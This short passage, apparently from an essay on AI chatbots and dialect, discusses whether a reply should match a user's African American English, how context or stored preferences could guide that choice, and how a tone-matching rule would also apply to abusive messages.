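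Dialect is a good test of that approach because a message in AAE is only weak evidence that the user wants a reply in AAE. If the same person asks for help with a text to a cousin and then with a cover letter, the context suggests a different variety for each. A chatbot with memory could also store the user's choice, which would be close to the setting that many of Sandoval and colleagues' participants wanted.

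The new wording may not change replies much. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

A simpler rule would be to match the user's tone, as xAI once told Grok to do, but that rule would apply to abuse as well as dialect.
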